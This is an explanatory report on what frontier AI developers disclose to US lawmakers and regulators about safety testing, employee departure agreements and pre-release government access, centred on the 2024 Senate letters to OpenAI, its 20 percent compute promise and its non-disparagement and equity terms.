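# What frontier AI developers disclose about safety testing, employee agreements and government access before release

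## Who asks AI developers for information, and on what authority

Frontier AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the limit of current capability. The best known are American: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Before they release a new model, they test it for dangerous abilities, such as finding security holes in software or helping someone build a biological weapon. By then, their own staff are often already using the model at work, a practice called internal deployment. Outsiders see little of this. Legislators, regulators and researchers mostly have to ask the companies what the tests showed, and no general federal law in the United States specifies what the companies must answer.

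People ask developers for four kinds of information, the most obvious of which is safety test results. Developers publish some of these results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Many also have a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Because the company writes both documents itself, people also ask for the other three kinds of information.

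One of these is the terms that employees sign, which matter because staff are often the only people who can tell whether a published account leaves something out. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids a person to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true or based on public information. AI companies can back up such terms with financial pressure because they pay their staff partly in equity. A company may threaten to take away a departing employee's vested equity (shares or share-like units already earned), or may exclude them from tender offers, the organised sales in which employees of a private company sell their equity to investors. Protected disclosures, by contrast, are reports of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate.

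Government testers want to examine a model before its release to customers or the public (pre-release access). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. Independent testers, which are organisations outside both company and government, want the same access. Some people also ask for an independent audit, which goes beyond testing one model to check whether a company's practices and statements meet a stated standard.

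### Six ways of asking

The table puts the ways of asking in order of legal force, weakest first.

| Way of asking | Who can use it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Public appeal | Anyone, from a former employee to a president | Bad publicity at most |
| Congressional letter | Any member of Congress | No legal penalty |
| Testing agreement | A government body or independent tester, if the company consents | The testers get no access |
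| Executive order | The president | Depends on the statute behind the order |
| Subpoena | A congressional committee; courts and some agencies have their own | Prosecution for contempt, or a civil suit |
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature | Whatever penalties the legislature wrote in |

A testing agreement carries more authority than a letter requesting information only once the company has signed it. The developer and tester negotiate which model the testers will see, when they will see it, and what they may do with the results, and the developer can refuse to sign if it dislikes the terms.

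### Letters and subpoenas

Any senator or representative may write to a company. In July 2024 five senators sent OpenAI twelve questions, on topics ranging from departure agreements to government testing, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office (2024) published. They signed as individual senators, not on behalf of a committee. They set a deadline, but OpenAI was not legally required to meet it.

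Congress's power to investigate belongs to the House and the Senate as bodies, and each chamber delegates it to committees. The Constitution does not mention this power, but the Supreme Court has inferred it from the power to legislate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a briefing from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, individual members other than committee chairs may seek voluntary cooperation from officials or private persons, but they cannot open an official investigation or issue a subpoena. The Justice Department takes the same view of members' requests to federal agencies, which may choose whether to respond.

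Even congressional committees that could compel a reply usually start with a voluntary request, and many recipients comply at least in part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). But in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court observed that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete" and concluded that Congress needs some means of compulsion.

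Congress can compel testimony or documents by issuing a subpoena, which the recipient has a legal duty to obey. Every standing committee of either chamber can subpoena private companies as well as officials. The inquiry must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose. Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI, but its committees can still investigate the subject because the Supreme Court said in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that the power covers inquiries about "proposed or possibly needed statutes".

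House committee chairs can generally issue subpoenas more easily than Senate chairs. Nearly every House chair can issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee. The Congressional Research Service reports that in the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and of its investigations subcommittee can issue one alone without the ranking member's consent.

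A company generally cannot ask a court to block a congressional subpoena in advance, so it has to refuse to comply before it can argue its case. The committee then reports the refusal to the full House or Senate, which can certify the matter to a federal prosecutor. Wilful refusal is a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in prison. Congress can instead seek a civil judgment that the company must comply. Both routes depend on another branch of government, because judges decide the civil suit and the executive branch controls the prosecution. The executive branch has claimed the discretion not to prosecute.

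Confidentiality is a poor defence for withholding documents from Congress. Federal courts have held that private parties may not do so on the ground that a law restricts public disclosure, because giving documents to Congress does not count as making them public. If a company is willing to talk but fears breaching a duty of secrecy, a committee can issue a "friendly subpoena", which gives the company legal cover. Many committees can also take depositions, in which their lawyers question a witness under oath and in private. A deposition may be more useful than a public hearing when an engineer knows how a safety test went but does not want to testify publicly.

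Democrats will take control of these powers in January 2027, having won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, among many other targets. Members who until now could only write letters will then be able to demand documents. Under the present rules, though, most Democratic chairs in the Senate will need a Republican's consent to act, and any contempt case will go to President Trump's Justice Department.

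### The White House commitments of July 2023

When the five senators wrote to OpenAI, they asked among other things how it planned to meet promises it had made to the White House a year earlier. Those promises date from 21 July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the request of the Biden administration. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no statute requires. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) and Apple followed in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

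*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text the White House published, begins with the companies' promise to conduct internal and external red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies were to give particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, a model's capacity to copy itself, its control of physical systems, and bias.

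The companies undertook to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), limit staff access to them, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing results. The other commitments cover labels for AI-generated images and sound, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

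The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. It offered no way to measure overall power. Read literally, it did not apply to a company whose models matched GPT-4 but did not surpass it. In the September version, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the White House instead used the company's own most advanced model as the point of comparison. This extended the commitments to weaker developers, but a company could still release a model slightly less powerful than its best without having to report on it.

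Other gaps matter more for the four kinds of information. The promises to red-team and to report apply to public releases, so they don't cover a model that stays inside the company. Companies have to publish their evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as is "responsible", and they judge that themselves. External red-teaming is done by experts the company brings in. No company promised to give the government access to a model before release or to let employees speak freely.

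The White House also attached no penalty to the commitments. On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the companies had not specified who would audit their technology or hold them to account. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that no one had set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public about progress. They also found the wording too loose to score compliance directly, so they broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covering the same subjects came into force.

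### Executive orders

Binding requirements followed three months later, in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it can place duties on private companies only where a statute gives the president that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence. The order required companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the government about the training, the security of the weights and the results of their red-teaming.

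According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), Republicans and industry regarded this use of the act as overreach. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, without needing a vote in Congress. This ended the duty to report, but he left the unenforceable 2023 commitments in place.

Under the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release; an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A clause quoted in CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* rules out reading the order as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so on paper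 a developer faces no penalty for declining.

In practice, cooperation looks less voluntary. Axios reported in July 2026 that companies still faced significant pressure to cooperate, and that OpenAI had announced the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model only after negotiating with the government. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the programme is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a partisan critic, but its charge fits what others have seen. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require government approval before any advanced model is released, and remarks that it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Such pressure can give the government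 access to a model, but it gives the public no right to see the results, and companies cannot look up in advance what they will have to do.

### The missing federal statute

A statute would settle both points and outlast a change of president. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general statute on frontier AI safety. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on 4 December, all still proposals. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties but expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

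The pending bills give an idea of what a refusal could cost. One House proposal would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of a powerful AI system, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Penalties under it would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For now, the statutes written for frontier models are state laws. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have both passed some.

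The federal government is again collecting promises from AI companies. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with Trump that the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. The accord is more specific than the 2023 text in that it now has dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety.

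## The 2024 Senate letters to OpenAI and the company's answers

Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner, all Democrats, and Angus King, an independent, wrote to OpenAI on 22 July 2024. OpenAI answered on 31 July. Over the next eight days the company received two more letters, one from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and one from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats. None of these lawmakers used a subpoena, so OpenAI could decide how much to tell them.

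### The press reports behind the letters

The senators cited articles published between May and July 2024. The Decoder's *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* lists their subjects: the departure of several safety researchers, vulnerabilities that had led to a hack, and employees' worries about OpenAI's safety practices. Vox and The New York Times had covered much of this. The Washington Post published two articles on consecutive days in July, one about the testing of a new model and one about whistleblowers' complaint over the company's non-disclosure agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets.

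The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May. According to the Post, OpenAI's safety team sped through tests meant to keep the model from causing catastrophic harm, to meet a launch date the company had set itself. OpenAI used "catastrophic" to mean incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to many people. Grassley (2024) wrote that several employees had told the newspaper that OpenAI "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety protocols. Warren and Trahan (2024) quoted a former employee who called the safety work "rushed and not very solid".

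OpenAI denied the charge. In a statement reposted by CapEdge, its spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but conceded that the launch had been "stressful for our teams". Both sides agree that the launch put staff under pressure but disagree about whether the testing suffered. An outsider could settle that only by seeing the test records or talking to the people who ran the tests. Florida sued OpenAI in 2026, and according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that the company brought the launch forward and that the safety testing was flawed.

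The Post's story also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's 2023 promises to the White House. The company had promised to test its models before release but had not committed to spending any particular amount of time on the tests, so it could squeeze them into a few days and still say it had tested.

### Twelve questions and one request for documents

The senators asked how OpenAI would meet its public commitments to prevent harm. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) gives the examples that a model could teach users to build bioweapons or help hackers develop new cyberattacks. The table groups the questions by subject and shows the kind of answer each called for.

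| Subject | What the senators asked | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (question 1) | Will OpenAI honour its promise to devote 20 percent to safety research? If so, how? If not, what is the percentage? | Promise, then a description or a number |
| Employee agreements (2, 3) | Will it stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement clauses? Will it remove other terms that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from tender offers? | Promises |
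| Concerns and retaliation (4, 6) | How can staff raise concerns? Have any of them raised concerns about cybersecurity? Does OpenAI follow the rules against retaliation that it imposes on its suppliers? | Descriptions and a yes or no |
| Theft (5) | How does it stop outsiders from stealing models and research? | Description |
| Independent experts (7, 8) | Do they test systems before release? Will they have a part in testing and governance? | Yes or no, and a plan |
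| Government testing (9) | Will it give US agencies its next foundation model to test before deployment? | Promise |
| After release (10, 11) | How does it monitor its models, what misuse has it seen, and how large must a problem be before it is likely to notice? Will it publish later assessments of their impact? | Descriptions, a number and a plan |
| White House commitments (12) | How will it meet them? | Document |

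(A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which a company builds its products.)

OpenAI could answer most of these questions with a promise or a description. Promises are easy to make, and usually nobody can check them until much later. Readers can learn from a description that a procedure exists, but only staff know whether anyone follows it. Requests for numbers and documents are harder to evade, but the senators made few of them. They explicitly requested documentation only in the last question, which concerned OpenAI's plans rather than its past conduct.

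The senators' largest omission was not asking for the GPT-4o test results, the dates of the tests or the name of whoever had approved the launch. They cited the Post's article when they asked whether independent experts could test systems before release. But OpenAI could have answered all twelve questions fully without giving Congress enough information to judge whether the Post was right.

In their most searching question, the senators asked how large a pattern of misuse had to become before OpenAI's monitoring would be "highly likely" to catch it. This matters because a developer that reports no misuse may have failed to detect any.

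### OpenAI's reply of 31 July

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nearly two weeks before the deadline. In a letter of at least six pages, he assured the senators that OpenAI was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The answers below cover the six questions for which the record of his reply is clearest.

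| Question | Kwon's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The 20 percent promise | OpenAI continues to uphold it | Partly answered |
| 2. Non-disparagement clauses | OpenAI will not enforce them, unless the agreement is mutual | Answered, with an exception |
| 3. Tender offers and other penalties | OpenAI has never cancelled anyone's vested equity and will not do so | Not answered |
| 4. Ways to raise concerns | Staff have an anonymous hotline, among other channels | Partly answered |
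| 6. Retaliation | The employee handbook forbids it | Answered |
| 9. Government testing of the next model | OpenAI is "moving towards an agreement" | Partly answered |

He was most forthcoming about non-disparagement clauses. He wrote that OpenAI had voided them for all current and former employees, and had told those employees so in May and again in July. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* notes the exception for mutual agreements, in which the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. An employee with such an agreement was still barred from criticising OpenAI, so the answer was not quite the blanket confirmation the senators had requested.

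The senators had named tender offers because a former employee excluded from such a sale would keep their shares but find them difficult to sell. Kwon responded instead with an assurance about cancellation, which left OpenAI free to exclude former employees from tender offers, whether or not it ever meant to.

Kwon's account of internal reporting had more substance. He wrote that in March 2024 the company had introduced an "Integrity Line" through which staff could raise concerns anonymously, including concerns about AI safety. (A policy OpenAI published later says the hotline began in April.) The company's handbook allowed employees to report to any local, state, federal or national government agency. But the senators had also asked whether employees had ever raised concerns about the company's cybersecurity, and Kwon did not tell them. Even a yes or no would have told them something about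 events inside the company that they could not learn from a handbook.

The senators had asked OpenAI to commit to government testing. Kwon replied only that the company was negotiating to give the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) early access to its next model. The two sides signed an agreement in August, soon after his reply.

Kwon also said, although the senators had not asked about it, that a "Deployment Safety Board" would approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. Warren and Trahan later had to ask what that level was.

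### What the 20 percent promise meant

OpenAI could answer yes to the question about computing power and mean any of several very different amounts. The company promised the computing power on 5 July 2023, when it announced a new "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's job was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. This research needs a lot of compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the team would have to compete for those chips with the company's commercial products.

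OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of the compute promise. Near the top, the company says it is starting the team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promises "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. It calls the new team its "chief basic research bet" there and says it expects many teams to contribute.

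The words "secured to date" matter because AI companies add computing power very quickly. A fifth of what OpenAI had in July 2023 would be a much smaller share of what it had a few years later. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has compute C in the first year and that this doubles every year. Its total over four years is then C + 2C + 4C + 8C = 15C. How much of this goes to safety depends on how one reads the promise.

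| Reading of the promise | Compute for safety over four years | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's compute, spread over four years | 0.2C | 1.3 percent |
| A fifth of the initial capacity, reserved for all four years | 4 × 0.2C = 0.8C | 5.3 percent |
| A fifth of all compute in every year | 0.2 × 15C = 3C | 20 percent |

The most generous reading yields fifteen times as much compute as the least generous one, and faster growth would widen the gap. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because the announcement doesn't define it and a company may count chips it has ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had already signed contracts for most of the chips it would use until 2027, the share could be close to 20 percent even under a strict reading of "secured to date".

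Journalists and politicians soon dropped the qualification. A 2023 South China Morning Post headline referred to a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe* described the commitment as 20 percent of the company's computing resources. The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety".

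The senators' paraphrase changed OpenAI's promise in two ways. It applied the promise to all of the company's compute, not just the compute secured by July 2023, which would require OpenAI to set aside far more compute. But it also widened the purpose from controlling superintelligent systems to AI safety in general, which would make the promise easier to keep because OpenAI could count work it was already doing.

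On each point, Kwon chose the version that required less of OpenAI. He kept the commitment's original base, the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured". He accepted the senators' broader purpose, writing that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company and not just one team. He also replaced the four years with a "multi-year period", which has no fixed end.

The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since OpenAI said then that many teams would contribute. But they were to contribute to superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI described as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If the company now counts that existing work towards the 20 percent, it has changed its promise.

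OpenAI's promise to the Senate covered only 20 percent of the compute it had already secured, but few readers of the news would have noticed that limit. Bloomberg's report, which NDTV carried, says that OpenAI would continue to allocate 20 percent "of its computing resources" to safety-related research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also left out the limit when he posted about the promise on 1 August.

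The wording of the senators' question made this easier. They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to honour the promise, so once Kwon said that it did, the question no longer required a number. If they had asked how many chip-hours OpenAI had used for safety research since July 2023, and how many in total, the meaning of "secured" would not have mattered.

### What OpenAI actually spent

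OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team two months before the letter, after both of its leaders resigned. In a footnote, the senators cited a Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which drew on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's regular quarterly compute budgets were far below that, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds.

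One of these people said nobody ever told the team that was supposed to use the compute how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried and failed to remove Altman, but another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Leike wrote under his own name after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or vested equity, so the terms of OpenAI's employee agreements also affected what outsiders could learn about its compute. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

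In an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (quoted at length by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*), four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it had received between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The team believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. According to the article, Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

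The 1 to 2 percent and the 1.3 percent in the invented example measure different things, though they are similar in size. The 1.3 percent is a share of all compute over four years of rapid growth. The New Yorker's sources were talking about a team that existed for less than a year, when OpenAI's compute had little time to grow beyond the amount it had secured. Even the smallest version of the promise, spread evenly over four years, would have given the team 0.05C in the first year, or 5 percent of that year's compute. By that standard, the team got less than half of what it was due.

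This still does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The estimates come from former insiders, most of them anonymous, and cover only one team. Under Kwon's reading, the company can also count compute used by other teams, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much that was. OpenAI could also have planned to use most of the compute late in the period, which runs until July 2027. But Murati's reported remark is hard to reconcile with such a plan, and compute provided that late would have been of little use to the team, which OpenAI dissolved in the first year.

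### Grassley's request for records

Grassley wrote to OpenAI the day after Kwon's reply and asked for different evidence. He had obtained the OpenAI whistleblowers' letter to the chairman of the SEC, and he worried that the company's agreements were keeping employees from making protected disclosures to regulators. His staff had requested records from OpenAI's staff in conversations on 19 and 29 July, and he now set a deadline of 15 August.

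He made three requests:

1. Has OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements? If so, send copies of the new versions.
2. How many employees have asked OpenAI since 2023 for leave to disclose information to federal authorities? Send all records of each request, including which authority it concerned, what the employee wanted to disclose and whether OpenAI agreed.
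3. How many SEC investigations has OpenAI faced since 2023, and what were the basis and outcome of each?

The contracts would have let Grassley's staff read the clauses themselves instead of relying on the company's summary. The request about disclosures could have helped test the whistleblowers' allegation that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If that was true, there might be records of employees asking for consent and being refused. An answer of zero would have been harder to interpret, since it could mean that employees had nothing to report or that they were afraid to ask.

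It is unclear whether Grassley got any of these records. He signed the letter as the senior Republican on the Budget Committee, which Democrats then controlled, so he could not have issued a subpoena on his own. He later became chairman of the Judiciary Committee and took up legislation instead. A press release from his office in that period, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still refers to the "alleged use" of restrictive agreements by AI companies. The word "alleged" suggests, but only weakly, that he had not read such contracts, because press offices often choose cautious words and the phrase covers the whole industry.

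### Warren and Trahan's follow-up

Warren and Trahan wrote on 8 August, after Kwon's reply, and asked for the numbers and documents behind his statements by 22 August. Kwon had told the five senators that staff could use an anonymous hotline. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports it had received, how many of those had reached the board of directors, what had come of them, and whether OpenAI had disciplined any of the employees who made them. Kwon had also written that the company had informed staff about the voided clauses in May and July. Warren and Trahan requested copies of both messages and of the revised documents.

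They also asked for every version of the employee handbook since January 2022, and asked which document prevailed if the handbook contradicted an employee's contract. This question bears directly on Kwon's assurance about government agencies. If the handbook says an employee may report to any agency but her contract says she needs the company's permission, she may well keep quiet unless someone tells her which document prevails.

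Another group of questions concerned safety reviews before release. Besides GPT-4o, the two lawmakers were worried about a 2022 test in India, in which Microsoft used GPT-4, then unreleased, in its Bing search engine before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this and then admitted it. The New Yorker later reported that Altman had spent hours briefing OpenAI's directors without mentioning the test, and that one director heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting.

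Warren and Trahan asked for an account of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols, and for a flowchart of the review process showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They also asked whether the planned agreement with the US AI Safety Institute would give the institute authority to delay or halt a model. The five senators had asked only whether government testers would get access, which may not give testers the power to act on a danger they find.

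The last group dealt with Altman's private investments, which were worth at least $2.8 billion according to press reports and included companies that did business with OpenAI. He held 7.6 percent of Reddit, for instance, and his stake gained $69 million when Reddit announced a deal to supply OpenAI with training data. Warren and Trahan argued that such holdings might strengthen his incentive to release products quickly. They asked for the company's conflict-of-interest policy and a list of any investigations into Altman's conflicts.

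It is not clear whether OpenAI answered this letter. The company later published a policy on raising concerns, which addresses a little of what the letter asked about. In it, OpenAI names the SEC and three other authorities to which staff may report, and says that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. Warren and Trahan had also asked how many people had used the hotline and what had happened to them afterwards, and the policy does not include that information.

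## Non-disparagement clauses and equity in departure agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that staff leaving OpenAI had to choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking equity they had already earned. Five days later she published some of the contracts from hundreds of pages that sources had leaked to her. She already had many of OpenAI's employee agreements when Grassley, Warren and Trahan asked the company for copies that August.

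### How OpenAI's terms worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which entitled the holder to a share of the company's profits. A holding company managed the units, and its incorporation documents set the conditions for keeping and selling them. For an employee who resigned, the process ran like this:

1. OpenAI sent her a letter explaining that she had to sign a "release of claims agreement" within 60 days to keep her vested units.
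2. In practice she could have far less time. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days, and the company resisted when people asked for another week or two to consult a lawyer.
3. The agreement went well beyond a release of claims, which normally means only that the employee gives up the right to sue. By signing it she also promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life.
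4. She had to keep the agreement itself secret. Even admitting that it existed was a breach.
5. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke her promise, she could lose all her vested units.
6. If she still held out, OpenAI had another threat available. It told one former employee, who had hired a lawyer, that unless he signed he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

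The last threat worked because OpenAI is a private company. Employees of a listed company such as Google can sell their shares on the stock market, but OpenAI's staff had to wait for a tender offer, and the incorporation documents gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part. The documents also allowed it to cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it had fired.

Former staff were at a disadvantage in OpenAI's tender offers even when the company let them take part. CNBC reported in June 2024 that in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. Their rounds also typically took place months later. Under the $2 million cap, a former employee with $6 million in units would have needed three rounds to sell them all, and OpenAI had held only three.

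It is doubtful whether a court would have enforced the promise of silence. A contract generally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A former employee who had signed one of these agreements wrote, in the discussion of the online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, that later legal advice suggested the whole document was unlikely to be enforceable. The same person had never realised that OpenAI might cancel the equity units or block their sale.

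But most people can't get a court to test a contract within seven days. An employee who thought the clause was probably void would still have had to risk her equity on that judgment, and Vox found that most former employees gave in.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI's governance research staff in 2022 and resigned in 2024, refused to sign the departure agreement. His vested equity was worth roughly $2 million, which he estimated was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

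Signing would have let him keep his units but barred him from ever criticising OpenAI or explaining why he didn't. He refused so that he could speak later if he needed to, though he expected to lose the units, which made up most of his family's wealth. He wrote afterwards that he did not yet know what he would want to say about OpenAI and was unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

By refusing, he avoided new obligations, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still limited what he could say after he left.

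Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024, after the terms had become public, that he still had his equity. But when he made his decision, he had no assurance that he would keep it, and he wrote about it as something he had given up.

His case also shows that the terms were perverse, because people who had earned more equity had more to lose by refusing them. Those people would usually be the longest-serving staff, who are also likely to know the most about how the company tests its models.

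### What OpenAI withdrew

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after the first Vox article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. That may well be true, but the clause could still have worked, since a company has no need to carry out a threat if people give in to it.

Altman also wrote that he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on the holding company's incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, which contained the power to cancel equity. Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. He had signed a separation letter setting out the 60-day condition. OpenAI did not directly answer when Piper asked how the clauses had got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

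Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the clauses, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. But people at OpenAI clearly knew about the threat, because they used it in emails to departing staff that spring. Altman's account came up again in April 2025, when former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reports that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, though he made the accusation under his own name in a court filing.

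On 22 and 23 May, OpenAI went further than Altman's apology. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore describes the release as covering a majority of past employees.

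This exception has some logic, since both sides give something in a mutual agreement, but OpenAI could have released these people while still keeping its own promise not to disparage them. Even if the exception covers few people, it may be important, because senior staff are better placed to negotiate a mutual agreement and tend to know more.

The May statements did not address tender offers. When Piper asked about exclusion from them, an OpenAI spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had always been eligible to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that the company changed its policy the next month to let current and former employees participate equally in its annual tender offers. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI loosened its rules for that winter's sale after criticism of earlier rounds,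 which had penalised former staff who joined competitors.

On share sales, the June policy gave former staff more than Kwon's letter to the senators, which promised only not to cancel equity. But a company can reverse such a policy more easily than a signed contract. Former employees had told Vox that the incorporation documents gave OpenAI so many ways to retaliate that giving up any one of them was little comfort.

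### What each term suppresses

Reports about OpenAI often used "NDA" for the whole set of departure terms. But the terms restrict different things, so a company can drop one and keep much of the overall effect.

| Term | What it restricts | What a former employee can still do |
|---|---|---|
| NDA | Revealing confidential information, such as an unpublished test result | Criticise the company using public facts |
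| Non-disparagement clause | Criticism, even if it is true and everyone knows the facts | Make neutral or favourable statements |
| Secrecy about the agreement | Telling others that she has promised not to criticise | Stay silent, without being able to say why |
| Equity condition | Nothing directly, but it puts a price on breaking the other terms or displeasing the company | Speak freely if she has no equity or can afford to lose it |

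Suppose an engineer leaves because she thinks her employer spent too few days testing a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. If the company drops its non-disparagement clause but keeps the NDA, she can say that it releases models too quickly, but not how many days the tests took or what they found. The company can then dismiss her complaint as vague, and outsiders cannot judge who is right. Most former OpenAI staff have been in roughly this position since May 2024.

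If the company instead dropped the NDA and kept the non-disparagement clause, she could publish the number of days but not call it too few. If it dropped both clauses and kept full control over tender offers, she could legally say whatever she liked, but she would have to guess which remarks might get her excluded from the next sale. She might then keep quiet about more than any contract would have required.

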